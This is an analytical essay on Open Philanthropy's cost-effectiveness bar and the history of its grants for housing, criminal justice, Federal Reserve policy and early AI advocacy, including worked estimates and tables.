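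Open Philanthropy's 2019 post *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* compares GiveDirectly's recipients, who lived on about $0.79 a day, or $290 a year, with the average American, who had $34,000 a year. Staff assumed that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling a person's income does the same amount of good whether the person is rich or poor. Giving $34,000 to an average American would double that person's income for a year. If GiveDirectly received the same sum and spent 10 per cent of it on overheads, the remaining $30,600 would double the incomes of 30,600 / 290 ≈ 106 recipients. Staff rounded this to 100 and called the standard the "100x bar". A $1 million campaign would meet it by saving the US government $100 million or by raising Americans' incomes by that much in total.

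To include health, staff valued a year of healthy life at $50,000, so a charity that saved one for $50 scored 1,000x. *A philosophical review of Open Philanthropy's Cause Prioritisation Framework* (Plant, 2022) observes that in practice the framework compares only two outcomes, higher incomes and longer lives. Staff therefore had to set dollar values for other benefits themselves. In criminal justice, according to a formula that Sempere quotes, they valued each year of prison avoided at $50,000 and each year of jail at $100,000. They then discounted the result for the chance that a reform would have happened anyway or would be badly carried out, and for other funders' share of the credit.

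Before those deductions, a grant at the 100x bar had to prevent a year in prison for every $500 spent. The $10 million grant to the Alliance for Safety and Justice would have needed to prevent 20,000 years of imprisonment, or 200,000 at 1,000x. About two million people are in American prisons and jails, so the higher figure equals releasing one in ten of them a year early.

### How the bar rose

In 2015 staff worried that GiveWell might run out of charities better than cash transfers. GiveWell then had three such charities, which it considered 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash, and they could use only about $145 million more in the short term. By the end of 2018 it had seven, with room for $290 million, and the best unfunded opportunities were about eight times as good as cash. On GiveWell's estimates, a US policy grant that just reached 100x would do about an eighth as much good as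 the same money given to one of these charities. Staff put the new standard at roughly 1,000x, within a range of 500x to 1,500x.

The alternative had improved, though the US grants were no less effective than before. The bar also depends on how much money the funder expects to have, because a richer funder can fund weaker opportunities as well as the best ones. In 2021 Open Philanthropy doubled the value it placed on a healthy year of life to $100,000. This alone would have raised the bar to about 1,300x, but growing assets and other changes brought it back to 1,000x. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) explains that the bar rose to about 2,100x in 2023, partly because the funder's assets had shrunk. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that it returned to 1,000x in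 July 2026, mainly because the organisation expected much more money in future.

### What staff found when they checked their grants

Between adopting the 100x bar and 2019, Open Philanthropy made roughly 300 grants, worth almost $200 million, in scientific research and the four US policy causes. Staff looked through the largest and found 33 cases in which the person recommending the grant had estimated its cost-effectiveness beforehand. Those 33 grants were worth $73 million, little more than a third of the total.

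All 33 grants scored at least 100x, which is unsurprising because staff were unlikely to recommend a grant they expected to fall below the bar. Only eight, worth about $32 million in total, scored 1,000x or more. More than half of that money went to Target Malaria, a scientific project to control mosquitoes, so less than $16 million in US policy grants could have reached 1,000x.

Open Philanthropy called these calculations "extraordinarily rough and uncertain". They relied on guesses about, for example, the benefit of a new home in an expensive city, the effect of monetary policy on wages and the probability that a grantee would change a policy. Staff expected the results to be too optimistic because programme officers assessed grants they already wanted to make. Many estimates also left out the possibility that an organisation's second million dollars would achieve less than its first, or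 that the research behind a policy was wrong. Staff thought better calculations would probably make the grants look even weaker.

A later comparison supports their suspicion. In 2025 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each assessed a sample of the other's grants. They largely agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did. Coefficient Giving could not isolate the cause of the gap, but said its policy grants required judgement calls about success rates and that GiveWell might be more sceptical of them.

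There were also arguments for continuing. The average score of the 33 grants, weighted by their size, was slightly above 1,000x, because a few very high scores made up for the rest. A successful set of grants in hits-based giving should show this pattern, though these high scores were still only forecasts. Staff also valued what they learned from causes where they could see fairly soon whether a grant had worked, and they planned no rapid changes.

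Staff tentatively concluded in the post that advocacy or research was less likely than they had thought to achieve enough if it helped only people in rich countries. They still thought advocacy for the global poor might outperform GiveWell's charities, and by late 2021 they had hired people to run new programmes on foreign aid policy and air pollution in South Asia.

### Sempere's estimate for criminal justice

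Sempere tried to estimate, as an outsider, the cost-effectiveness of criminal justice reform. He modelled a national campaign costing 10 to 100 times what Open Philanthropy had spent, and gave a range for each input. His software fits a skewed curve to each range, and the averages in the table come from those curves.

| Input | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|
| People in prison or jail | 1.5–2.5 million | 1.96 million |
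| Reduction in that number | 25–75% | 46% |
| Healthy years of life lost per year inside | 0.2–6 | 1.87 |
| Years by which the campaign speeds up reform | 5–50 | 20.2 |
| Chance of success | 1–10% | 4.0% |
| Share of the result due to the money | 50–100% | 72% |
| Cost | $2–20 billion | $8.1 billion |

Multiplying the first six averages gives about 990,000 healthy years of life. Dividing the cost by this gives about $8,160 per healthy year. Sempere used the same method to estimate $690 for GiveDirectly and $245 for the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets. On these figures, criminal justice reform was about 12 times as expensive as cash transfers and 33 times as expensive as bed nets.

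Sempere had originally published a figure of $76,000, but commenters pointed out a mistake in how he had averaged his results. For example, if a $1 million grant is equally likely to save 1,000 years of life or 10, the cost per year saved is either $1,000 or $100,000, an average of $50,500. But the grant saves 505 years on average, so the expected cost is about $1,980 per year saved. Sempere added the corrected figures and advised readers to pay more attention to the range, from $1,300 to $290,000.

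The funder's own estimate was more favourable. In a 2020 interview that Sempere quotes, Chloe Cockburn put the programme at around 250x, compared with 1,000x for GiveWell's charities. But she thought the true figure was closer to 1,000x, partly because emptying a jail bed for a year might be worth $250,000 instead of $100,000. That change would raise a grant concerned only with jails from 250x to 625x, so her higher figure also depended on her other arguments, such as the unusual political opportunity.

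### Objections to the estimate

The critique drew a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gooen, who had given feedback on a draft, thought other capable people might arrive at quite different numbers. One commenter, Josh, who disclosed that he had received money from Open Philanthropy, offered different numbers himself. He suggested that the funder might initially have expected a 5 to 50 per cent chance of success for $500 million to $5 billion. He also noted that the US incarceration rate had already fallen by 20 per cent between 2008 and 2019.

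Using Josh's range only for the chance of success reduces the cost per healthy year from $8,160 to about $1,630. Using his cost range as well reduces the result to about $410 per healthy year, which is better than GiveDirectly but worse than bed nets. If Sempere's other inputs stay the same, the average chance of success would have to rise from 4 to 48 per cent to match GiveDirectly, and even certain success would not match the Against Malaria Foundation.

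Sempere replied that a funder can take credit for a fall in imprisonment only if the fall would not have happened anyway. Some of his assumptions also favoured reform. His average estimate of prison's harm implies that a year in prison is worse than losing a year of life. Roodman had valued a year of freedom at half a year of life, and using that figure raises the cost to about $30,500.

Another commenter, who estimated the impact of policy campaigns for Charity Entrepreneurship, objected to the size of the budget. In its case studies, a new charity typically needed $1–1.5 million for a 10 to 50 per cent chance of changing a policy. Sempere answered that such charities choose unusually easy targets, such as tobacco taxes in poorer countries, while reducing sentences in the United States is unpopular and requires changing many laws. The commenter acknowledged that the case studies might overrepresent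 successes.

The disagreement is partly about what a typical grant was for. Sempere separately estimated that a campaign to close Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, would cost $837 per healthy year, only about a fifth more than GiveDirectly's cost. But he found few other grants with such a clear path to a result.

He had also left out the savings from running fewer prisons, the higher earnings of people released and any increase in crime. In reply to a comment, he tried adding a roughly one-in-four chance that reform would do as much harm as he had expected it to do good, which cut the expected benefit almost in half.

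Open Philanthropy's staff disagreed with several of Sempere's points. They said that working with Cockburn had taught them a great deal about funding advocacy, lessons they expected to use elsewhere. Sempere had complained that half the money came after the 2019 post. Staff replied that the budget had stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, before the programme became independent, and that spending only seemed to jump in 2019 because they recorded multi-year grants in full at the start.

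Sempere's model depends too heavily on guesses to show how good the criminal justice grants were. But Open Philanthropy also believed that the grants did less good per dollar than GiveWell's charities, and disagreed with Sempere mainly about how much less.

### A separate threshold for AI

Open Philanthropy did not apply its 1,000x bar to grants meant to protect the far future. It kept separate budgets for different moral outlooks, a practice it called worldview diversification. To compare malaria nets with work on AI risk, staff would have had to decide how much the lives of people not yet born should count, and they could not have learned that from studies of either programme.

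Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave an early cost-effectiveness estimate for longtermist grants in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. She estimated that the funder could reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points for every $20 billion spent, or $200 trillion per "world saved". She based this on research to speed up the response to new diseases. She considered the estimate conservative and thought work on AI was better value.

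Cotra's conservative figure of $200 trillion is $25,000 per life when divided among eight billion people. In 2021 Open Philanthropy estimated that charities at GiveWell's margin could save a child's life for about $6,000 to $7,000. By these estimates, preventing a catastrophe was worse value than global health if only people alive today counted, but could be far better value if future generations also counted.

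The threshold for AI grants has remained less explicit than the one for global health. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) refers to grants "clearly above our bar" but gives no number for that bar.

### Would early AI advocacy have met the standard?

All the AI figures in this illustrative calculation are invented. Suppose a $10 million campaign could win a law that lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. If eight billion people have an average of 40 years left to live, they have 320 billion years between them, and the law would save 32 million of those years on average.

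If a healthy year is valued at $100,000, a grant at the 1,000x bar must save at least one healthy year for every $100 spent. The campaign would therefore have to save 100,000 years, which would require a 100,000 / 32 million ≈ 0.3 per cent chance of success. It would need a 0.03 per cent chance at the 100x bar and 0.05 per cent at Cotra's threshold. Even without counting future generations, a campaign that was very likely to fail could have met the standard.

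That assumes the campaign could do no harm. Subtracting the expected harm, as Muehlhauser did, gives the highest chance of harm at which the campaign would still reach 1,000x.

| Chance that the campaign does good | Highest acceptable chance of harm, if the harm is as large as the benefit | Highest acceptable chance of harm, if the harm is three times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
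| 5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 19.7% | 6.6% |

With these figures, raising the bar tenfold makes little difference, but the balance between help and harm is crucial. The rising standard can therefore help explain why Open Philanthropy became less enthusiastic about US policy, but not why it was cautious about AI advocacy.

The result also depends heavily on how much a law would reduce the risk. If the reduction were one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the campaign would need a 31 per cent chance of success even if it could do no harm. Staff had no data for choosing between the two figures.

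Even if advocacy had cleared the bar, it might still not have been the best choice, because it also had to compete with research and other uses of the AI budget.

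## Campaign histories: housing and criminal justice

In housing and criminal justice, Open Philanthropy usually chose the broad aims of reform and let its grantees decide which laws to pursue. It wanted more homes in expensive cities and fewer people in prison, and it kept funding groups that worked towards these aims even when their bills failed. The housing groups have won more over time, while voters and legislators have reversed some of the criminal justice reformers' gains.

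### Experiments in Washington and Seattle

The first housing grants went to groups in Washington, DC, and Seattle. Staff did not know what kind of work would be most useful, so they tried research, local organising and support for an existing reform plan at about the same time.

In September 2015, Open Philanthropy gave $97,865 to the Urban Institute, a think tank, to study what was holding back homebuilding around Washington and to bring officials, builders and campaigners together for a day. The research had no practical effect. In Open Philanthropy's *Urban Institute — Land Use Convening*, staff said the main risk was that the project would be too "academic" and might produce a good report on the obstacles to building without doing anything to remove them.

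The meeting took place in Washington in March 2016. Staff thought it was well run and that the participants agreed about a great deal, but it produced no proposals they wanted to fund immediately. They concluded that "more explicitly advocacy-oriented activity" might work better, and decided not to prioritise similar projects in other cities. In AI governance, by contrast, staff responded to uncertainty about policy by funding more research. One reason is that the Washington participants already agreed on much of what should change, so another study would have added little.

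The organising grant went to Greater Greater Washington, a blog about local policy that its founder, David Alpert, ran mostly with volunteers on less than $25,000 a year. With $275,000 from Open Philanthropy and a separate gift from Cari Tuna, the blog could plan for a budget of about $260,000 a year and three paid staff, including a housing organiser. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they would be surprised if the group had much effect on housing policy in the short term. They thought the grant was worth the risk because so few groups were organising people in favour of new homes, and a small group might grow and find other donors. They also foresaw no "specific major risks of causing harm", which they could not say of the CSET grant in 2019.

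In Seattle, Open Philanthropy had specific reforms in mind. The mayor had appointed a 28-member committee of developers, business people and affordable housing advocates, who agreed on a "grand bargain" under which the city would allow denser building and developers would have to include some cheaper homes. The two sides had previously been deadlocked over fees on new construction. In October 2015 Open Philanthropy gave the Sightline Institute, a local think tank, $400,000 over two years to help persuade the city council and the public. It gave another $50,000 to Seattle for Everyone, a coalition that included developers, unions and environmentalists.

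Staff only had to decide whether the Seattle plan, which local people had already agreed on, deserved support. They noted that the grant could fail if the council rejected the plan, Sightline's work made no difference, or the final reforms didn't match the funder's priorities. The council adopted the citywide rezoning in 2019. That December, Open Philanthropy announced another $600,000 for Sightline, this time to build coalitions across Washington and Oregon.

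### From city councils to the California legislature

In April 2018 Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to California YIMBY, a new 501(c)(4) working on state law. Open Philanthropy had funded its founders before. In 2017 they had sponsored a bill that became law and strengthened the Housing Accountability Act, which limits cities' power to reject new housing.

Staff had several reasons for moving to the state level. California has about half of the country's most expensive metropolitan areas. People search for homes across city boundaries, but each city decides only what to allow within its own. States have the constitutional authority over land use and can take back powers they have given to cities. Staff had also seen criminal justice campaigners win statewide changes "without enormous resources".

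Open Philanthropy's *California YIMBY — General Support (2019)* describes a further grant of $2 million over two years and compares local campaigns with statewide ones. Cities such as Palo Alto and Cupertino had each been permitting 100 to 200 new homes a year, compared with about 100,000 in the whole state. To produce as many homes per dollar, a campaign in one of these cities would have to be 500 to 1,000 times easier than a statewide one.

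Staff valued the benefits of each extra home in coastal California in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. About a third came from lower rents, which shift money from landlords to tenants, who are generally poorer. The rest came from the higher earnings of people who could move to or stay in a high-wage area. If each extra home produces $200,000 in benefits, the $2 million grant would reach the 100x bar by adding 1,000 homes, or 1 per cent of what the state permitted in a year. It would need to add 10,000 to reach 1,000x.

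The staff still called the first grant "unusually risky", partly because new organisations often struggle to hire the right people. They gave the money as general support, so it did not depend on any particular bill.

This flexibility mattered because the most ambitious bills kept failing. California YIMBY began with SB 827, a 2018 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to allow denser housing near public transport. CEQA Developments (2025) reports that both this bill and its successor, SB 50, met strong opposition and failed, SB 50 in 2020. Open Philanthropy's staff evidently did not consider their grants a failure when the bills were defeated. It gave the group $2.6 million in 2021 and, according to Longterm Wiki's *California YIMBY — General Support (2023)*, another $3 million in 2023. Including a matching grant in 2018 and the money for planning a ballot measure, its published grants to California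 YIMBY totaled $8.65 million by the end of 2023.

Wiener's third attempt, SB 79, succeeded. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. It lets developers build within about half a mile of major transit stops, including buildings of five to eight storeys near light rail and rapid bus lines. The bill passed the state Senate 21 to 8 and the Assembly 43 to 19, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. Supporters had to compromise to pass it. The original plan was for the bill to cover all of California, according to Commercial Observer's *Newsom Signs Historic Housing Density Bill Against L.A.’s Wishes*.

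### How much credit the housing grantees deserve

California YIMBY can reasonably claim some of the credit for SB 79. In the group's *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Housing Legislation*, its chief executive, Brian Hanlon, called the law the realisation of California YIMBY's "foundational goal". But SPUR (2025), a San Francisco Bay Area policy organisation, also sponsored the bill and called its own role in developing it "instrumental". The Davis Vanguard (2025) reported that a third group, YIMBY Action, organised more than 2,500 calls to lawmakers. Open Philanthropy had funded YIMBY Action too.

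Other donors also paid for the campaign. Grantable's *California YIMBY*, which draws on tax filings, lists $1.25 million from the Dechomai Foundation in 2022 and $750,000 from the James Irvine Foundation in 2020 and 2021. The Irvine Foundation and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, invested in California housing and later published a guide for future funders, *Advancing Housing Affordability in California* (2026).

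Nobody can say whether SB 79 would have passed without Open Philanthropy. Its most plausible contribution was keeping a professional campaign going through two defeats. If each home is valued at $200,000, Open Philanthropy's $8.65 million in grants would achieve a 1,000x return by producing about 43,000 additional homes. By December 2026 the law had been in force for only five months, too short a time to count them.

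Besides SB 79, Open Philanthropy says its grantees were involved in laws that made it easier to add a second, smaller home to a plot in California and Seattle, and in California laws that allowed housing on commercial streets and ended parking requirements near transit. In Washington State, they worked on bills for small blocks of flats and similar "middle housing". Cities can resist housing laws after they pass. In 2020 the funder gave $500,000 to YIMBY Law, which sues cities that do not comply with state housing law.

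City campaigns could also be worthwhile if the city was big enough. Open New York, another grantee, helped pass New York's "City of Yes" in 2024, the city's largest zoning reform in more than 60 years. The reform reduced parking requirements and made it easier to turn offices into homes. In *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, Berger and Reid (2025) cite the city planning department's estimate of 80,000 additional homes over 15 years. The department was forecasting the effects of its own plan, and Open New York's share of them is unknown.

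### A cause for both parties

Housing reform does not divide Americans neatly by party. In Seattle, Open Philanthropy backed an alliance of developers and social justice groups, and in California the main fights were between the state and local governments. Los Angeles opposed the state housing bill SB 79 even though Democrats controlled both the city and the state. The campaigns made enemies, but Open Philanthropy did not have to side with one national party against the other.

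In March 2025 Open Philanthropy moved its housing work into a new Abundance and Growth Fund, which planned to spend at least $120 million over three years on housing, scientific progress and other ways to increase economic growth. Good Ventures promised half, and other donors promised the rest. Open Philanthropy had already given almost $27 million for housing reform since 2015. Berger and Reid pointed to interest from both parties: Kamala Harris had campaigned on cutting red tape for homebuilders, and Doug Burgum, Donald Trump's interior secretary, had earlier called for zoning reform. By August 2026 the fund was also supporting work on energy, and Coefficient Giving listed "cross-partisan collaboration" among its aims.

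Berger and Reid still warned that "political winds can shift rapidly", as had happened in other causes the funder supported. They said this was partly why they had committed to only three years, which they thought was enough time to see early signs of progress while still being able to change course.

### Choosing a person instead of a strategy

In criminal justice, staff delegated much more. By November 2014 they had probably spoken to between 100 and 200 experts, more than for any other cause, but they still thought they knew less than most of the people they interviewed to run the programme. According to GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* (2015), they therefore wanted someone able to develop a good strategy after starting, rather than someone whose strategy they agreed with.

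They tested strong candidates mainly by spending several hours asking them what they would fund and why. Many had a detailed plan for one approach, such as ballot measures, but little to say about others. Chloe Cockburn could compare a wide range of approaches. She had worked on the campaign against mass incarceration at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a large civil rights organisation, and was well connected in the field. Staff spoke to eight people who knew her work and paid her for a ten-hour trial, which included responding to a paper's argument that longer sentences for some crimes might do more good than harm.

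Staff's biggest reservation was that they had little evidence of Cockburn's "political savvy and strategic judgment", and they could not tell how far the ACLU's advocacy had reduced imprisonment. They were also not sure that she would agree with them if Roodman's review found that prison prevented more crime than she believed. They hired her anyway, to recommend at least $5 million of grants a year. Berger and Karnofsky planned to question her proposals closely at first and then rely increasingly on her judgement.

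Open Philanthropy made a similar bet in AI when it backed Jason Matheny at CSET. But AI strategy had no field comparable to the one Cockburn was joining, which had dozens of established campaign groups and leading figures whom staff could ask about her.

### Prisons, prosecutors and conservative voters

Cockburn's strategy, which Open Philanthropy approved in 2016 and last updated in December 2019, included a list of promising reforms, such as ending mandatory minimum sentences. But she usually gave grantees general support and let them choose which laws to pursue, for three reasons. Political conditions could change quickly. Officials could respond to one reform by using a different kind of enforcement, leaving as many people locked up as before. And she thought the problem was mainly political, so the quality of the campaign usually mattered more than the exact policy.

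Cockburn was wary of narrow goals. In bail reform, for example, a campaign could get people out of jail before trial, only for courts to make them wear electronic monitors, which she thought might do more harm than good in the long run. She also did not plan to put much money into research, because other funders were already paying for it.

Staff wanted to reduce imprisonment without increasing crime, and thought a well-designed set of reforms could do this, but they decided not to require it of each reform they supported. They were thus willing to accept some risk of harm from an individual reform because they were confident about the overall direction, a confidence Muehlhauser did not have about AI policy.

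One of the first large grants under Cockburn helped launch the Alliance for Safety and Justice in 2016. *Supporting the Launch of the Alliance for Safety and Justice* (Toner, 2016) announced $1.75 million for the Alliance's charitable arm and a personal gift of $250,000 from Cari Tuna to its 501(c)(4) arm. The Alliance followed the model of a California group that had organised crime victims to support reform. That group's sister organisation had run the campaign for Proposition 47, a 2014 ballot measure that reduced several minor felonies to misdemeanours and moved the savings into prevention and treatment. In the measure's first year, California's prison and jail population fell by an estimated 13,000.

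A second reform of that size would have made the alliance a very good investment. If 13,000 fewer people were locked up, the alliance's later $10 million grant would reach the 100x bar in about 18 months and 1,000x in about 15 years. This assumes the grant was responsible for the entire reduction, but no single grant in a large campaign is responsible for the whole result.

Prosecutors were another priority. The work of the researcher John Pfaff persuaded Cockburn. Pfaff attributed most of the growth in imprisonment to the rising number of prosecutors and their greater use of felony charges. Most chief prosecutors in the United States are elected, so changing their behaviour meant getting involved in local politics. In 2016 the funder gave $350,000 to publicise misconduct by elected prosecutors. It later gave $250,000 to Faith in Texas to organise religious communities before and after elections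 for district attorney. Longterm Wiki's *LA Voice — Prosecutor Accountability* records $150,000 for a Los Angeles group to help organisers in "setting the context for reform-minded prosecutor candidates".

Cockburn also tried to reach conservatives. Faith in Texas worked partly with white evangelicals, and the funder supported a project at the American Conservative Union Foundation. It also funded Just Liberty, a Texas group whose appeals to centre-right voters might influence Republican lawmakers. Just Liberty received $530,000 in 2016 and later a $320,000 exit grant, a final payment to cover about 18 months of work. The exit grant was partly for "lobbying and outreach", so the funder openly paid for lobbying in criminal justice too, although the earlier comparison of grants included no example from that field.

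These conservative grants were small compared with those to progressive organisations. The Texas Organizing Project, which mobilises voters on several progressive causes, received $4.2 million in 2019 alone, according to Sempere. Cockburn also looked for grantees with "a sophisticated analysis of race and racial justice", which probably favoured groups on the left. Critics saw the work as partisan. InfluenceWatch, a website run by the conservative Capital Research Center, describes the fund Cockburn now manages as "left-of-center".

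### What counted as success

The programme measured success by how much imprisonment fell. Cockburn thought that, in the political climate of the time, legislation could cut a state's incarceration by at most about 25 per cent over ten years. She believed reformers could go further only by changing public opinion and building a movement led by people who had been in prison.

That made many grants difficult to judge. In *With More Donors on Board*, Cockburn described herself as a "first believer" who backed promising groups before other foundations did, and accepted that this "doesn't always work". In 2016 she gave Voice of the Experienced, a New Orleans group for people who had been in prison, more than its entire annual budget. That year she also made the first grant to the Florida Rights Restoration Coalition, which two years later led a successful ballot campaign to restore voting rights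 to people with felony convictions. Cockburn stressed that the coalition's leader, Desmond Meade, had worked on the issue for years before the grant. The measure was an important victory, but it did not directly reduce the number of people in prison.

Cockburn also saw some groups settle for weak reforms so they would have something to report to their funders. In two states, she had seen campaigners pass a bill without involving local community groups, and a later legislature erase it "with no one fighting for it". She therefore preferred to build groups that could defend a law after it passed.

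### The move to Just Impact

Cockburn left with the programme in November 2021 to lead Just Impact. Open Philanthropy's grant record later listed the launch money as $52 million, slightly more than announced. Five other donors committed $39 million, including $30 million from one anonymous donor.

Robinson and Berger gave the rising bar as their main reason, and did not describe criminal justice reform as a failure. They thought the team had influenced other funders and contributed to "some notable wins", and hoped that independence would help it attract more donors. They also saw the move as an experiment. In future, Open Philanthropy might specialise in choosing causes and starting programmes, then let successful ones become independent.

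### Elections and reversals

The most visible defeats came after Open Philanthropy had decided to leave. In June 2022 San Francisco voters recalled Chesa Boudin, their reform-minded district attorney. Inside Philanthropy's *A Criminal Justice Reform Funder Expands its Footprint, State by State* reported that reform candidates were still doing well elsewhere in California, and that another funder, The Just Trust, was putting $7.4 million into reform in Alabama, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma. The investor George Soros defended his support for reform candidates in RealClearPolicy's *Why I Support Reform Prosecutors* (2022), arguing that justice and safety reinforce each other.

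California voters turned against some criminal justice reforms in November 2024. Los Angeles County replaced its reform-minded district attorney, George Gascón, with a challenger who promised a tougher approach. Voters across the state also approved Proposition 36, which again allows felony charges for some repeated thefts and drug offences. It reversed part of Proposition 47, the measure whose success had led Open Philanthropy to launch the Alliance for Safety and Justice.

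Reformers in Florida lost some of their gains sooner. In 2019 the state legislature required people with felony convictions to pay their court fines and fees before they could vote, which kept many of them from using the right the ballot measure had restored.

Much of the work survived. Proposition 36 left most of Proposition 47 in place, and some people in Florida did regain the vote. Just Impact has funded dozens of groups since 2021. But reform programmes also depend on federal grants, which the president's appointees can redirect. The Marshall Project (2025) quotes Gene Hamilton, a Justice Department official in Trump's first administration, who saw the department's grants as an unusually good way to support a president's agenda.

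These elections show that a reform can reduce the number of people in prison for several years while losing the public support it needs to last, a risk that a measure of imprisonment alone can miss. They do not show that the reforms increased crime, since voters can turn against a policy for many reasons. A failed housing bill delayed that campaign, but Wiener could introduce another. Some criminal justice victories, however, gave opponents something to campaign against.

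Open Philanthropy's staff had feared a similar backlash against early AI regulation since at least 2016. The recalls and ballot defeats in California came years later, so they cannot have caused this fear. At the time, criminal justice gave staff more reason for optimism about advocacy, and they cited its success when they took their housing campaign to the state level.

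## Campaign histories: macroeconomic policy and immigration

Open Philanthropy expected most of its macroeconomic and immigration grants to achieve little, at least at first. This makes them a better comparison for AI than the housing or criminal justice grants, as Karnofsky suggested in 2016. Staff kept funding a macroeconomic policy campaign after they began to doubt its demands. They also paid a think tank to prepare for an opportunity for immigration reform that they did not expect for years.

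### Jobs and inflation

The Federal Reserve must promote both maximum employment and stable prices, and it aims for inflation of 2 per cent. Lower interest rates encourage businesses to hire but can also push prices up. In 2014 inflation had been below the target for some time, and the economy still had room to create jobs. Open Philanthropy staff thought the Fed worried too much about inflation and should wait longer before raising rates.

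Open Philanthropy based this view partly on surveys of life satisfaction. It cited three studies, mostly of European countries, in which an extra percentage point of unemployment did 1.7 to about 5 times as much harm as an extra point of inflation.

These ratios could not settle the question. By conventional estimates, holding unemployment one point below its sustainable level for a year would leave inflation half a point higher indefinitely. If a point of unemployment is five times as bad as a point of inflation, that year produces a gain of 5 units, followed by a loss of 0.5 units every year, so the total loss exceeds the gain after ten years. With a ratio of 1.7, this takes less than three and a half years.

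The argument for low rates therefore depended on the state of the economy. Inflation was below target, so a small increase in it would be welcome, and the public expected it to stay close to 2 per cent. Staff also thought it was easier to correct a late rate rise than an early one. The Fed can raise rates as far as it needs to, but has much less room to cut them once they reach zero.

Some prominent economic models instead implied that central banks should give inflation 10 to 20 times as much weight as unemployment. Staff did not rely much on these models, partly because they were unfamiliar with the methods. Berger did most of the research, and Open Philanthropy admitted on the grant page that the subject was too complex for colleagues to check every claim.

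### The Fed Up campaign

The Center for Popular Democracy, a progressive organising group, ran Fed Up with unions, think tanks and community groups. Open Philanthropy gave $100,000 in 2014 to get the campaign started. Staff thought the campaign made sense only if low rates suited the economy and most outside pressure on the Fed was for higher ones. They believed both were true, but were "unusually uncertain" about the grant.

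There was little reason to expect success, because the Federal Reserve is meant to resist political pressure. When it raised interest rates sharply around 1980, protesters mailed it keys to represent homes that nobody could afford to build, with no apparent effect. Open Philanthropy staff reasoned that even a less than 0.1 per cent chance of causing a major policy change could justify the funding.

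They also argued for funding one side of a debate even if they had misjudged it, because a campaign is more likely to succeed when it is right. Suppose lower rates are equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm. If the campaign has a 2 per cent chance of changing policy when it is right and a 1 per cent chance when it is wrong, its expected value is (0.5 × 0.02 × 100) − (0.5 × 0.01 × 100) = 0.5 units. If both chances are 2 per cent, the expected value is zero.

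This argument depends on officials being able to tell good advice from bad. That is plausible for the Fed, which employs many economists and gets new figures on jobs and prices every month. It would have been less plausible for AI regulation in 2016, when lawmakers had no comparable evidence about the risks.

Fed Up also wanted the public to have more say in choosing the presidents of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks, who take turns voting on interest rates. Staff found this demand easier to defend than the one for low rates, though they could not say how much good it would do.

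The campaign gained access quickly. Its members protested at the Fed's annual gathering in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, in August 2014 and met Janet Yellen, who then chaired the Fed, that November. Two months later the Fed announced a new council to hear from communities. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Popular Democracy* (2016) says Fed Up was "very likely" responsible but acknowledges that there was no direct evidence. By the end of 2015 the campaign had met ten of the regional presidents. But staff doubted that it had changed officials' views and believed it had little influence over the choice of three new regional presidents that year.

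### Paying for a campaign they might disagree with

Staff's doubts changed over the years, but the grants continued.

| Date | Grant for Fed Up | Staff's view at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $100,000 | "Unusually uncertain" about the grant |
| February 2015 | $750,000 | Unlikely to change interest rates, and possibly wrong about which way they should go |
| 2016 | $1.43 million | "Unusually risky", because Fed Up might one day want rates that were too low |
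| February 2017 | $1.1 million | "Less confident" about the right policy for the time being |
| 2018 | $1.2 million | Still less confident, but worth funding through the next recession |
| November 2019 | $600,000 | The same |
| 2020 | $465,000 | Useful for building support for full employment during the pandemic downturn |
| Undated exit grant | $500,000 | About one more year of support |

In addition, Open Philanthropy recommended $31,500 in 2016 for the centre's 501(c)(4) arm, mainly for lobbying.

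By 2017 unemployment had fallen, and staff could imagine disagreeing with Fed Up about whether interest rates should go up or down. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Popular Democracy* (2017) explains that staff kept funding the campaign because it might "prevent extraordinary harm" in the next recession. They wanted an experienced group in place by then, even if they disagreed with some of its demands in the meantime.

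The think-tank grants had a similar purpose. In June 2016 the funder gave $500,000 to the Economic Policy Institute and $200,000 to the Roosevelt Institute. Their researchers would study what the Fed could do once interest rates were at zero, design spending programmes that start automatically in a recession, and argue against raising rates too soon. In Open Philanthropy's *Economic Policy Institute* (2016), staff guessed that the work was "relatively unlikely to affect policy" but that its benefits would be worth many times the money spent if it did.

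Open Philanthropy staff helped to launch Employ America in 2019. According to Open Philanthropy's *Employ America* (2019), the group's leader, Sam Bell, had been a consultant to both Open Philanthropy and Fed Up. Published grants to Employ America and the Center for Popular Democracy total at least $11 million. About four-fifths of that dates from February 2017 or later, after staff had become less confident about the right policy.

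### The Federal Reserve changes course

In August 2020 the Fed adopted a new policy framework much closer to what the grantees wanted. Jerome Powell, Yellen's successor, announced it after what he called the Fed's first public review of its framework (Powell 2020, *New Economic Challenges and the Fed's Monetary Policy Review*).

One change was a "makeup" strategy, under which the Fed would aim for inflation somewhat above 2 per cent after a period below it. For example, four years at 1.5 per cent followed by four at 2.5 per cent would average 2 per cent, though the Fed did not commit to a formula. The other change was to respond only to "shortfalls" from maximum employment, rather than to "deviations" in either direction, so low unemployment would no longer be enough reason to raise rates. BBVA Research's *Fedwatch* (2020) notes that the Fed also described maximum employment as a "broad-based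 and inclusive goal", which sounds similar to Fed Up's language.

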